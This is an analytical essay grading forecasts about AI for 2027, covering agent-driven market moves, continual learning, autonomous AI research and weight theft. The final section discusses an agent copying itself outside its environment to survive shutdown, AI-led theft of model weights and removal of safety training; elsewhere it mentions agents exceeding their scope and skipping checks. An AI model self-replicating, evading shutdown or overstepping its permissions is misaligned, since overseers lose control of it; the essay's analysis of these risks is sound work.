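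The GameStop episode is a closer precedent, because huge numbers of small investors bought the same stock. Many of them encouraged one another on Reddit, and the price peaked on 28 January 2021. SEC staff concluded that positive sentiment had sustained the rise more than forced buying by investors who had bet against the company. They took more than eight months to reach that conclusion, even though they could read the public discussion.

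| Event | Date of the final staff report | Delay | Latest date for a similar event, with the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 30 September 2010 | 147 days | 14 May 2027 |
| GameStop peak, 28 January 2021 | 14 October 2021 | 259 days | 22 January 2027 |

The last column assumes that Benaich publishes the next edition on 8 October 2027, about ten months after early December 2026. If an inquiry took as long as the one into GameStop, the abnormal move would have to happen within about seven weeks of early December. If it were as quick as the flash crash inquiry, that window would be a little over five months. Investigators now have better order data than in 2010, but they would also have to work out which orders came from agents, a task neither earlier team faced.

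Officials can act faster when they need to prove less. In February 2021 the SEC suspended trading in 15 small companies, citing questionable trading and social media activity. In a similar order, it could cite AI agents within days of a strange move. Exchanges can also be quick to explain their own errors. The New York Stock Exchange took about a day to attribute its chaotic opening on 24 January 2023 to a manual error. An official attribution before October 2027 is therefore possible, but a full investigation would probably finish too late.

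### Which official statements would count

A staff report should count, even though such reports usually carry a disclaimer that they don't represent the agency's official view. Both inquiries above produced staff reports, so excluding them would rule out the most likely form of evidence. An enforcement action, though it often takes years, should also count if the regulator alleges that agents' correlated orders moved a particular stock, because the prediction requires an attribution, not a court's agreement.

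A speech is harder to judge. It would count as a regulator's attribution if the SEC's chairman used it to describe an investigation's finding about a particular move. One commissioner's guess would be much weaker, and a general warning about agents shouldn't count. An exchange notice would be enough if it named the cause, but an ordinary trading-pause notice only gives a code for the type of halt. A suspension order that only raised the possibility of agent trading would be closer to a partial than a hit.

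Officials have so far issued warnings. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In July, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned of herding and flash crashes (*Flash Crash durch KI-Integration*, 2026). Neither institution is a US regulator.

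The clearest US warning came on 23 June, when Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC to ask whether it had evaluated the risk that agents trained on similar data would herd. They requested an answer by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply as of 13 August.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, has paid more attention to agents that brokers use themselves. On 7 December it warned that these agents can exceed their intended scope and be hard to audit (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Its suggested safeguards include keeping them out of trading systems, whereas Robinhood lets its customers' agents trade overnight.

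No US regulator or exchange appears to have attributed a stock move to retail investors' AI agents by early December 2026. More warnings shouldn't earn partial credit, although Benaich gave partial credit to an earlier prediction that an attack would cause an emergency debate, on the basis of a scheduled UN meeting. Half credit would be reasonable if an official report named retail agents as a minor cause of a move, or if a foreign regulator attributed a move to them.

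## An agent that halves its failure rate on the job

The first research prediction is that an AI agent "halves its failure rate on new tasks" after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. Benaich calls this "a practical measure of continual learning". Companies mostly don't publish their agents' failure rates, which adds to the difficulty Lee saw in grading this prediction.

A fair grade requires that the month's work caused the agent's failure rate to halve. The prediction's literal wording requires only that the rate halve after the work, but a drop caused by customers sending easier requests would hardly show that the agent had learned.

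The 2023 edition predicted that self-improving agents would "crush SOTA" (easily beat the best existing results) in a complex environment such as a major video game or science. The State of AI Report scorecard lists that prediction as a miss. The new one requires a smaller advance and includes a number.

### How an agent can learn on the job

Continual learning means improving through a series of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. Most agents do little of it, because developers freeze a model's weights before release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent can work out how to handle a hard case one day and have to work it out again the next.

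*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, describes learning as an update to two things:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

U is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. The stored state is everything the agent keeps outside the model's weights. It belongs to the harness, the software around the model that chooses what the model sees, runs its tools and checks its output. This leaves an agent several ways to improve while its base model stays the same:

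- It can keep notes. After mishandling a refund, it might record that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Anthropic offers a feature called "dreaming" that reorganizes agents' notes between sessions, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.
- It can save records of earlier attempts and show the model the relevant ones when a similar task arrives.
- It can turn a procedure that worked into a skill, a set of instructions or a piece of code to use again.
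- It can get better tools, or a better harness generally. Engineers usually make these changes, but another AI system can also propose them after studying the agent's failures.
- Its developer can train the weights further on one customer's tasks.

*Vestrum* (2026) reports that automatic changes to the harness, learned from a few long episodes and fixed before testing, improved results on unseen tasks in all five settings tried. But a change that seems like an obvious improvement can backfire. During development, programs that re-examined every finished answer corrected five wrong answers on one test but made nine correct ones wrong.

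### Whether training for one customer is a model upgrade

Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 during the month would clearly be a model upgrade. Training the existing model on the customer's work is harder to classify. Developers often do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior for one customer without changing the original weights.

Training that changes the agent's weights should count as learning on the job if it uses only the month's work. If the developer adds examples from other customers or from a stronger model, the result no longer shows what the agent learned from its own customers. A strict grader could say that the adapted agent runs on a different model because its weights have changed, but people normally use "upgrade" for a newer or better model from the developer, and researchers have studied continual learning through changes to weights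 for decades.

This could become difficult to check. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains a deployed agent's weights behind an ordinary chat interface, so a customer might not notice any change. On one adversarial task, this training improved the agent's performance in later scenarios more than keeping the experience in the model's context (the text it can process at one time), and the agent forgot less.

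An agent can also use notes from a stronger model. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at a set of banking tasks. When Tablan and colleagues gave it the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had made while working on the same tasks, its success rate rose to 28.9%, compared with an average of 17.0% while it built up its own notes. Mistral Large's weights never changed, but much of the gain came from another model's work, so a result like this shouldn't satisfy the prediction.

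### The coding study in Benaich's essay

To show that better tools and context can make agents more capable, Benaich cites *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went from solving 52.5% of 100 programming tasks to 65.5% with unchanged weights. The prediction is about the failure rate, and GLM-5.1's fell from 47.5% to 34.5%, a reduction of about 27%. To halve its failure rate, the model would have needed to solve 76.25% of the tasks.

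The other two models in the study improved less:

| Model | Solved with the minimal harness | Solved with the full harness | Reduction in failures | Success needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 27% | 76.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 19% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 18% | 76.0% |

None of these agents learned from experience. Zhang and colleagues designed three harnesses themselves and ran every model twice with each harness on the same 100 tasks. The minimal harness kept adding to one long history, didn't retry failed tools and didn't check the agent's work. The full harness compressed the history, retrieved useful earlier steps, checked each step and could return to a saved point after an error. The study supports Benaich's point that a model can do better without new weights, but it doesn't show that an agent could discover such improvements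 by working for customers.

The minimal harness was also easy to improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three existing coding harnesses with three models on 642 tasks. The choice of harness explained only 0.29% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that harnesses mattered almost eight times as much as models, but the two results seem to conflict partly because they use different units. A share of 0.29% corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 2.7 percentage points between harnesses, compared with 5.4 points for GLM-5.1's three scores. Deliberately weak harnesses also leave more room for improvement than ones programmers already use, and a company's agent would probably start its month with one of the better ones.

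### Repeated tasks and new ones

The prediction requires an agent to do better on tasks it hasn't seen. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that an agent can learn to do a task it previously failed, such as cancelling a particular kind of order, which is useful but narrower.

Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the memory system they tested, had agents attempt 97 banking tasks four times each with a simulated customer. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, so its failures fell from 71 to 49, or 31%. Mistral Large went from nine solved tasks to 23, so its failures fell by 16%.

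The first round is the relevant one for the prediction because every task was new, but an agent reaching the later tasks had notes from most of the earlier ones. Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks with these notes and 22 without memory, while Mistral Large solved nine with notes and six without. Both differences could be due to chance. The paper suggests that the tasks may have had little in common, since each depended on its own rule.

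Even perfect notes might not have halved the failures. The best models normally solve about 25% of these banking tasks, and only about 40% when testers give them the necessary documents. Having the documents therefore eliminates only a fifth of the failures, and the rest must have other causes, such as mistakes in applying the rules.

The best evidence on new tasks comes from *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a November 2026 study by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of related tasks in each of four environments, and repeated this with the tasks in five different orders. They scored the model's attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so the scores measure what it had learned from earlier ones.

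With its weights fixed, and with past successes kept in its context, the model's average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. That is 29% fewer failures. Training an adapter as well raised success to 51.6%, a reduction of 32%. The averages hide large differences between the environments:

| Environment (number of tasks) | Success without learning | Best result with fixed weights | Best result with context and weight updates |
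|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one code library (22) | 13.4% | 39.4% (30% fewer failures) | 39.9% (31% fewer) |
| Using file and office apps (21) | 57.7% | 78.2% (48% fewer) | 76.8% (45% fewer) |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated lab (22) | 15.6% | 53.2% (45% fewer) | 58.1% (50% fewer) |
| Fixing queries to one database (44) | 28.5% | 32.7% (6% fewer) | 36.3% (11% fewer) |

The model halved its failures in the simulated laboratory, provided that training an adapter doesn't count as an upgrade. It passed the threshold by about 0.3 percentage points, less than the margin of error, and the table shows the best of several methods, which makes the results look better. But the scores include the first tasks in each series, when the model had learned almost nothing. The reduction by the end of a series was probably larger than the average, and the prediction is about performance at the end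 of the month.

Customers' work would be harder to learn from in some ways. The model made 16 attempts at once at each task, and a grader then reported how each had gone. A customer wouldn't normally let an agent send a payment 16 different ways and then tell it which was right. The tasks within each environment were also closely related, so a new task was something like measuring another temperature rather than doing an unfamiliar kind of job.

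The study also found that learning can change how an agent fails. The model reused what it knew, so it left fewer tasks unfinished, but it also skipped some checks and submitted more wrong answers on the code and database tasks. Training the adapter by trial and error restored some of the checking. A company that counted unfinished tasks and wrong answers equally could announce a lower failure rate even though its customers received more wrong answers.

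Agents using a stronger model in a more varied setting improved less. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and the Canadian institute Mila trained Gemini 3.6 Flash agents on blocks of 50 tasks and tested them on separate tasks. Three methods for learning without changing the model's weights raised average success by only 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The comparison is clearest in three of the series, and in the best of these, one method raised success from 69.6% to 75.8%, which means about 20% fewer failures.

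Part of the problem was that agents forgot what they had learned. In one series, the agent first had to learn to ask users for missing information, then faced tasks where it had all the information it needed and lost credit for asking. One method improved success on the first kind of task by 15.5 points during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. A customer's work can change in the same way within a month, for instance when a shop replaces its returns policy.

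Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured learning in a way that fits the prediction well. They compared each agent with a copy that had no memory of earlier tasks, and divided the improvement by the most it could have been:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If the score is a simple success rate, this gain equals the share of failures eliminated, so halving the failure rate means a gain of 50%. The best agent averaged a gain of 25.4% across six fields, including disease forecasting, software and poker. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its whole history in context, which worked better than most systems built to manage memory. Claude Code, a coding agent, reached 65.1% in sales forecasting alone. That test scored the quality of forecasts rather than counting failures, but the result suggests that an agent could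 pass 50% in a field where the same patterns recur.

These experiments used at most a few hundred tasks. A busy customer service agent could handle thousands in a month. It might learn more from them, or it might accumulate so many notes that it struggles to find the right one. Newer models may also learn better than the ones tested. So far, though, halving failures on new tasks looks possible for an agent with one narrow job and a high initial failure rate, and much less likely for an agent with varied work.

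### A fair test

The simplest test compares an agent's failure rate in its first week with the rate a month later, but too much else can change in between. Customers may learn to write clearer requests, the company may send difficult cases to people, and engineers may improve the tools. The developer may also replace the model, which could raise or lower the failure rate. Benaich found Opus 5 worse than Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 good again.

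A control agent solves most of this. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle insurance claims:

1. Before the month begins, the company randomly sets aside several hundred claims that the agent won't see.
2. It makes two copies of the agent, with the same model version and the same tools. One works for customers and keeps what it learns. The other does no work.
3. After a month, both copies attempt all the claims set aside, with the same limits on time and attempts. Neither can save notes during the test.
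4. Reviewers who don't know which copy produced an answer grade it by a definition of failure chosen in advance.

Both copies get the same tasks, so the difficulty is equal. The company should remove any claim that closely matches one from the month's work, since it wouldn't really be new. The working copy may change its own harness, but engineers have to leave both harnesses alone. Otherwise, their changes could produce a reduction like GLM-5.1's 27% without any learning.

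The test needs enough tasks to rule out luck, and the better the agent, the more tasks that takes. The table shows how many tasks each copy would need to attempt for an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level, if the two copies attempted separate sets of tasks.

| Failure rate without the month's experience | Failure rate with it | Tasks for each copy |
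|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 23.75% | 63 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 906 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

Giving both copies the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are hard for any agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained about 32% of the variation in success. If that were true of the insurance claims, about 140 claims would be enough instead of 199. But 65% of the variation came from differences between runs, so an agent can easily fail a task that it would solve on another try.

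Detecting an improvement is also easier than showing that failures have halved. If one copy failed 40 of 200 tasks and the other failed 20 of a separate 200, the true reduction could plausibly be from 18% to 70%. With 2,000 tasks each and the same failure rates, the range would narrow to 41% to 57%. Requiring that much precision from a forecast about business software would be unreasonable. A measured reduction of at least 50% should be sufficient if the test is big enough to show that the agent really improved.

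Small tests are a particular problem when a company has many customers to choose from. If an agent fails 20% of the time and never learns, comparing 50 tasks before the month with 50 after it will still show failures halving about one time in sixteen. A company with 100 customers could expect about six of these apparent successes, and it would naturally want to publish them.

### Whether a company's own figure would count

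The Japanese technology group Rakuten has already reported a much bigger improvement. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company credits agents that learn from every session with "97% fewer first-pass errors". Anthropic's *Inside Rakuten's plan to turn every employee into a builder* gives the same percentage as a reduction in "initial critical errors", which could be a different measure.

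The 97% reduction in errors is impressive, but it doesn't show that the prediction has come true. One task can contain several errors, so failed tasks may not have fallen by the same percentage. The figure also doesn't separate new tasks from repeated ones, and Rakuten's explanation mentions "mistakes the system has already learned to avoid", which sounds more like repeated tasks. Without a control agent, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the memory.

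Judging by his past grades, Benaich might accept a figure like this anyway. According to the State of AI Report scorecard, a 2022 prediction that new audio tools would attract 100,000 developers was a hit because two companies each claimed more than a million users, although users aren't necessarily developers. Another prediction from that year was a hit because of a report about how much text OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The wording of the new prediction doesn't require an independent test either.

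Rejecting every company's own results would be too strict, because few outsiders can watch an agent work for customers for a month. A company's figure should count if it comes with the failure rates, the number of tasks, the model version and a comparison with an agent that lacked the month's experience, but a percentage alone in a product announcement shouldn't be enough. The figure would be more convincing if an outside evaluator or a named customer had checked the data.

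No published result appeared to meet all the conditions by early December 2026. The simulated laboratory came closest on the numbers, but it had no customers. A company could start a one-month trial as late as August 2027 and still publish the results before the next edition. A well-run trial that reduced failures on new tasks by 40% would deserve partial credit. So would one that halved failures only on repeated tasks, although that would be less interesting because an agent can do it largely by remembering the answers.

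## An autonomous AI team that beats human-led research

Benaich's next research prediction is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research "on equal time and compute, setting its agenda". Model research is work on making AI models better, for example by finding a way to train them with less computing power. The wording in the launch essay is "its own agenda", which makes it clear that no human manager decides what the AI team studies.

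Benaich hopes the result will show whether models can have "better research taste than the best researchers". By taste he means choosing experiments, recognizing promising directions and knowing when to abandon a familiar approach. But the prediction doesn't mention the best researchers, so an AI team could fulfill it by beating an average human-led team, and the best researchers might still have better taste.

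### Who does the research at Anthropic

Benaich's essay cites an estimate by Anthropic that its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index in four steps:

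1. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude grader rated the level of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people), which Epoch AI had proposed.

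At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the measured work in August, but none of it reached AL5.

The index measures who does the work, not how good the results are, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic and still produce worse research than people would have. No human-led team did the same tasks for comparison, and people decided which tasks were worth doing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the "AI leads" stage as one where AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. That would be close to what Benaich predicted, but a task can reach AL4 without AI making those decisions.

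The rise from under 1% to 26% is still remarkable for six months, though a scale with so few levels can make a change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading in February, a modest gain in Claude's independence could have moved many of them across it. Claude also graded itself, and a different grader would have been better. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

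METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at the pace of progress instead. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

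This is better evidence that AI improves research than the index is, because it concerns results. But people and AI achieved the faster pace together. For the prediction to come true, AI working without people in charge has to do better than human-led research.

### Winning on a score that people chose

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small system that automates part of the research process. After a person writes the instructions, an AI agent works alone. It edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU (a chip used for AI), and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved, reverses it if not, and then tries another.

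The improvements also worked on a larger model. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. Tobias Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). He also used a variant on Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages, and Willison (2026) reports that dozens of small changes made Liquid 53% faster.

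The gains carried over to a larger model, so luck probably doesn't explain them. But autoresearch wasn't tested against human researchers, and a person had already chosen the goal and the score. The five-minute limit also means the agent would throw away changes that make a model learn more slowly at first but better later. A researcher with good taste might keep working on such an idea.

Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient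 the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs could become 52 times faster. The gap between 52 and 4 is still large enough that AI has clearly overtaken people at this kind of work.

The winner of such a test is easy to identify because everyone is trying to improve the same number. Games also have clear winners. The State of AI Report scorecard lists a 2018 prediction about the video game StarCraft as a hit because DeepMind's program beat one of the world's strongest players 5-0. But two research teams that choose their own questions may produce results that nobody can rank. For example, one might find a cheaper training method while the other discovers why models make mistakes in long documents.

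A shared score would solve this, but if the score is narrow, such as how fast each team trains a particular model, neither team has to decide what is worth studying. The more precisely Benaich defines "beats", the less room the AI team has for "setting its agenda".

A reasonable compromise is to give both teams a broad aim, such as training better language models, and judge the results with a wide range of tests that neither team has seen. The AI team would then have to decide whether to work on the data, the model's design or the training method, and when to stop. It wouldn't be completely free to choose its own aim, but human researchers aren't either, since their employers pay them to improve models.

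### Equal time and compute

The closest result to the prediction comes from a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel and tried again. Two human researchers had worked on the same problem. The score was the share of a gap that each side closed:

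share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' 23% would mean a score of 64.6%, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%.

The agents designed every experiment, which is part of what Benaich means by taste. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

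The agents also worked for much longer. The two researchers spent about a week on the problem, or about 80 hours in total if each worked 40 hours. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic's essay doesn't give a compute figure for the researchers or mention whether they used AI. The agents might have won just because they had ten times the hours, although it is hard to believe that the researchers would have gone from 23% to 97% just by working longer.

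Ten agents working around the clock could finish 800 hours of work in a little over three calendar days, less than half the researchers' week. "Equal time" could mean equal working hours or an equal deadline. If it means equal working hours, the AI team would have to stop after a few days or the people would have to work for months.

An equal deadline is more sensible, because the ability to work in parallel and without sleep is a real advantage of AI. The compute limit can prevent the AI team from winning just by adding agents, provided it includes the compute used to run the agents as well as their experiments. A team of 100 agents would then have less compute left for training models than a team of ten.

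The length of the contest also matters. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 test of research engineering, gave AI agents and human experts the same time limits. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved greatly since then, so people would need much longer to catch up today, if they could at all. But the prediction sets no minimum length, and an AI team that wins a one-day contest might lose one that lasts a month. The result of a longer contest would also depend more on whether agents can learn from their own work.

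The human team should be allowed to use AI, since "human-led" means only that people are in charge. Little of Anthropic's research now happens without AI, so a team that had to write all its own code would poorly represent human-led research in 2026. Allowing AI makes the prediction much harder to fulfill, because if both teams have the same models, the AI team can win only if the models do better without human leadership than with it.

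### Whether AI has research taste

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of taste, the choice of what to do next. Its researchers took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

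These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that 20% applies to Mythos Preview, it would win about 42% of the time in an even mix of the two kinds of moments. The judge also had more information about the person's idea than about the model's, because only the person's had been tried. So by spring 2026 the models could often correct a researcher's mistake, but there was no sign that they had better judgment overall.

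Benaich thinks models may need different training data to develop taste. Scientific papers mostly leave out failed experiments and rejected alternatives, so a model trained on them learns little about what researchers decided against. If that is the obstacle, the leading labs are well placed to overcome it, since their own records contain thousands of these decisions.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that more compute and data can't give AI systems the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, perhaps a different kind of model. But Anthropic thinks a general stall in progress is unlikely, and suggests that this judgment might be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems couldn't do at first but later learned.

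The investor Ben Horowitz is more doubtful. He said models don't yet meet four conditions for building improved successors, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

Others expect AI to take over research very soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors, less than a year away. An unnamed contact at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would surpass human researchers in nine months, around July 2027. But the contact offered no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026).

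Mowshowitz's extrapolation has better support, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. But much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where taste matters least. AI could keep improving at those tasks for some time before it becomes good at choosing research questions.

However, an AI team might not need better taste to win. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas come years apart. Agents that try hundreds of ordinary ideas could beat a few people who try twenty good ones. That would fulfill the prediction without answering Benaich's question about taste.

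A win is better evidence of taste when compute is scarce. If each team has enough compute for only thirty long experiments, both will run about thirty, and the team that chose better ones will probably win. Speed matters most when each team can run thousands of short experiments, and agents are much faster.

### An experiment that would settle it

A frontier lab could run a fair contest in about a month:

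1. Three experienced researchers form the human-led team. They may use the same AI models as the AI team.
2. Both teams receive the same code, data and notes on past experiments. Their aim is to find a better way to train language models, and nobody tells them which part of training to study.
3. Each team has four weeks and enough compute for about thirty substantial training runs, minus whatever it spends on running agents. People may stop the AI team for safety reasons but may not advise it.
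4. Each team submits one training method. An outside group uses both methods to train larger models at equal cost, without knowing which method came from which team.
5. The outside group compares the two models on a broad set of new tests.

Training larger models would guard against the problem in Anthropic's safety project, where a solution worked in the experiment but didn't transfer well. The tests would have to be difficult as well as new. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. The lab should also record every instruction to the AI team, since a hint from a researcher in the second week could decide the contest.

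One lucky idea could decide a single contest, so the lab could run 16 and require the AI teams to win at least 12. If the two sides were equally good, the AI teams would pass only about 4% of the time. If the AI teams' true win rate were 80%, they would pass about 80% of the time. Running the contests would take 48 researchers away from normal work for four weeks, which is expensive but possible for a large lab. The prediction doesn't require repetition, though, so one clear win under rules announced in advance should be enough to fulfill it.

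### Whether a lab would publish the result

A lab that won such a contest would want to announce the win but would have good reasons to hide how its agents achieved it. The winning training method and the instructions that made the agents good researchers would both be valuable to competitors.

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. If a contest between an AI team and human-led researchers were reported the same way, readers could learn the result and who had checked it without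 seeing the winning method.

Safety commitments could make such a result awkward to announce. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A lab whose AI team had beaten its own researchers would struggle to claim that its models were below such a threshold. On the other hand, Anthropic has promised to publish more detail about how AI speeds up its work, and it chose to report the 20% figure, which makes its models' judgment look worse.

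A loss is less likely to become public than a win. If several labs ran private contests and published only the wins, an AI team would appear better than it was. Registering each contest with an outside evaluator beforehand would prevent this, and the evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could handle the registration.

Benaich should accept a result with a secret training method if independent evaluators have confirmed the budgets, the scores and the absence of human direction. A company's announcement that its agents "outperformed our researchers" shouldn't be enough, although Benaich has accepted companies' own figures before. No result so far meets the conditions, and the agents' work in Anthropic's safety project also predates the prediction. A new win with equal budgets on a problem that people had chosen would deserve partial credit. That seems the most likely outcome by October 2027,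 because labs already run such projects and would only have to match the budgets. Benaich also gave partial credit for the 2025 prediction about scientific discovery, where the importance of the agents' results was disputed.

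## Stolen model weights and a self-copying agent

Benaich predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal "the complete weights of a closed frontier model" from a leading lab. He also predicts that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after the original is shut down. The public may learn of either event only if someone discloses it, and a lab whose weights were stolen would have good reasons to keep quiet. The predictions' grades therefore depend heavily on who has to disclose what.

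### What complete weights are worth

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, each with its own weights. If a large part of the weights is missing, the output is nonsense. Thieves missing only a small part might be able to train a replacement, but that would take time and money and produce a slightly different model.

Thieves with all the weights could run the model on their own hardware without the developer watching. When Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that hackers were using Claude, it banned their accounts, but it couldn't have stopped them from using a stolen copy. Thieves could also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) points out that further training can undo the safety training of open-weight models, and the same would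 apply to stolen weights.

The files are large, which gives a lab some protection. Air and colleagues used a 122-billion-parameter model that takes up about 119 gigabytes. Labs don't publish the sizes of their closed frontier models, but a trillion-parameter model stored the same way would take up about a terabyte. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than nine days, which gives the lab much longer to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

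Benaich would also have to decide which labs and models qualify. A theft from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the three labs he places at the frontier, should count if the model was still among the best. Stealing a model that its developer had replaced two years earlier wouldn't fit the prediction.

### Imitating a model through its answers

Some reports of "stolen" AI are about distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese AI companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

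An imitator can distill a model without breaking into the lab, by asking the model a great many questions, collecting the answers and training another model to respond similarly. The new model has different weights and learns only what the answers reveal. A lab can close suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that imitators can also buy conversations between the model and other customers, which is harder to stop.

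The word "stolen" could still mislead a grader. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. A competitor could have used these records to make distillation cheaper, but it still wouldn't have had any of OpenAI's weights. Distillation therefore shouldn't earn the prediction even a partial grade, however much it helps the competitor.

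As of early December 2026, no lab or government appears to have confirmed that a person or an AI has stolen the complete weights of a closed frontier model.

### How well labs protect their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

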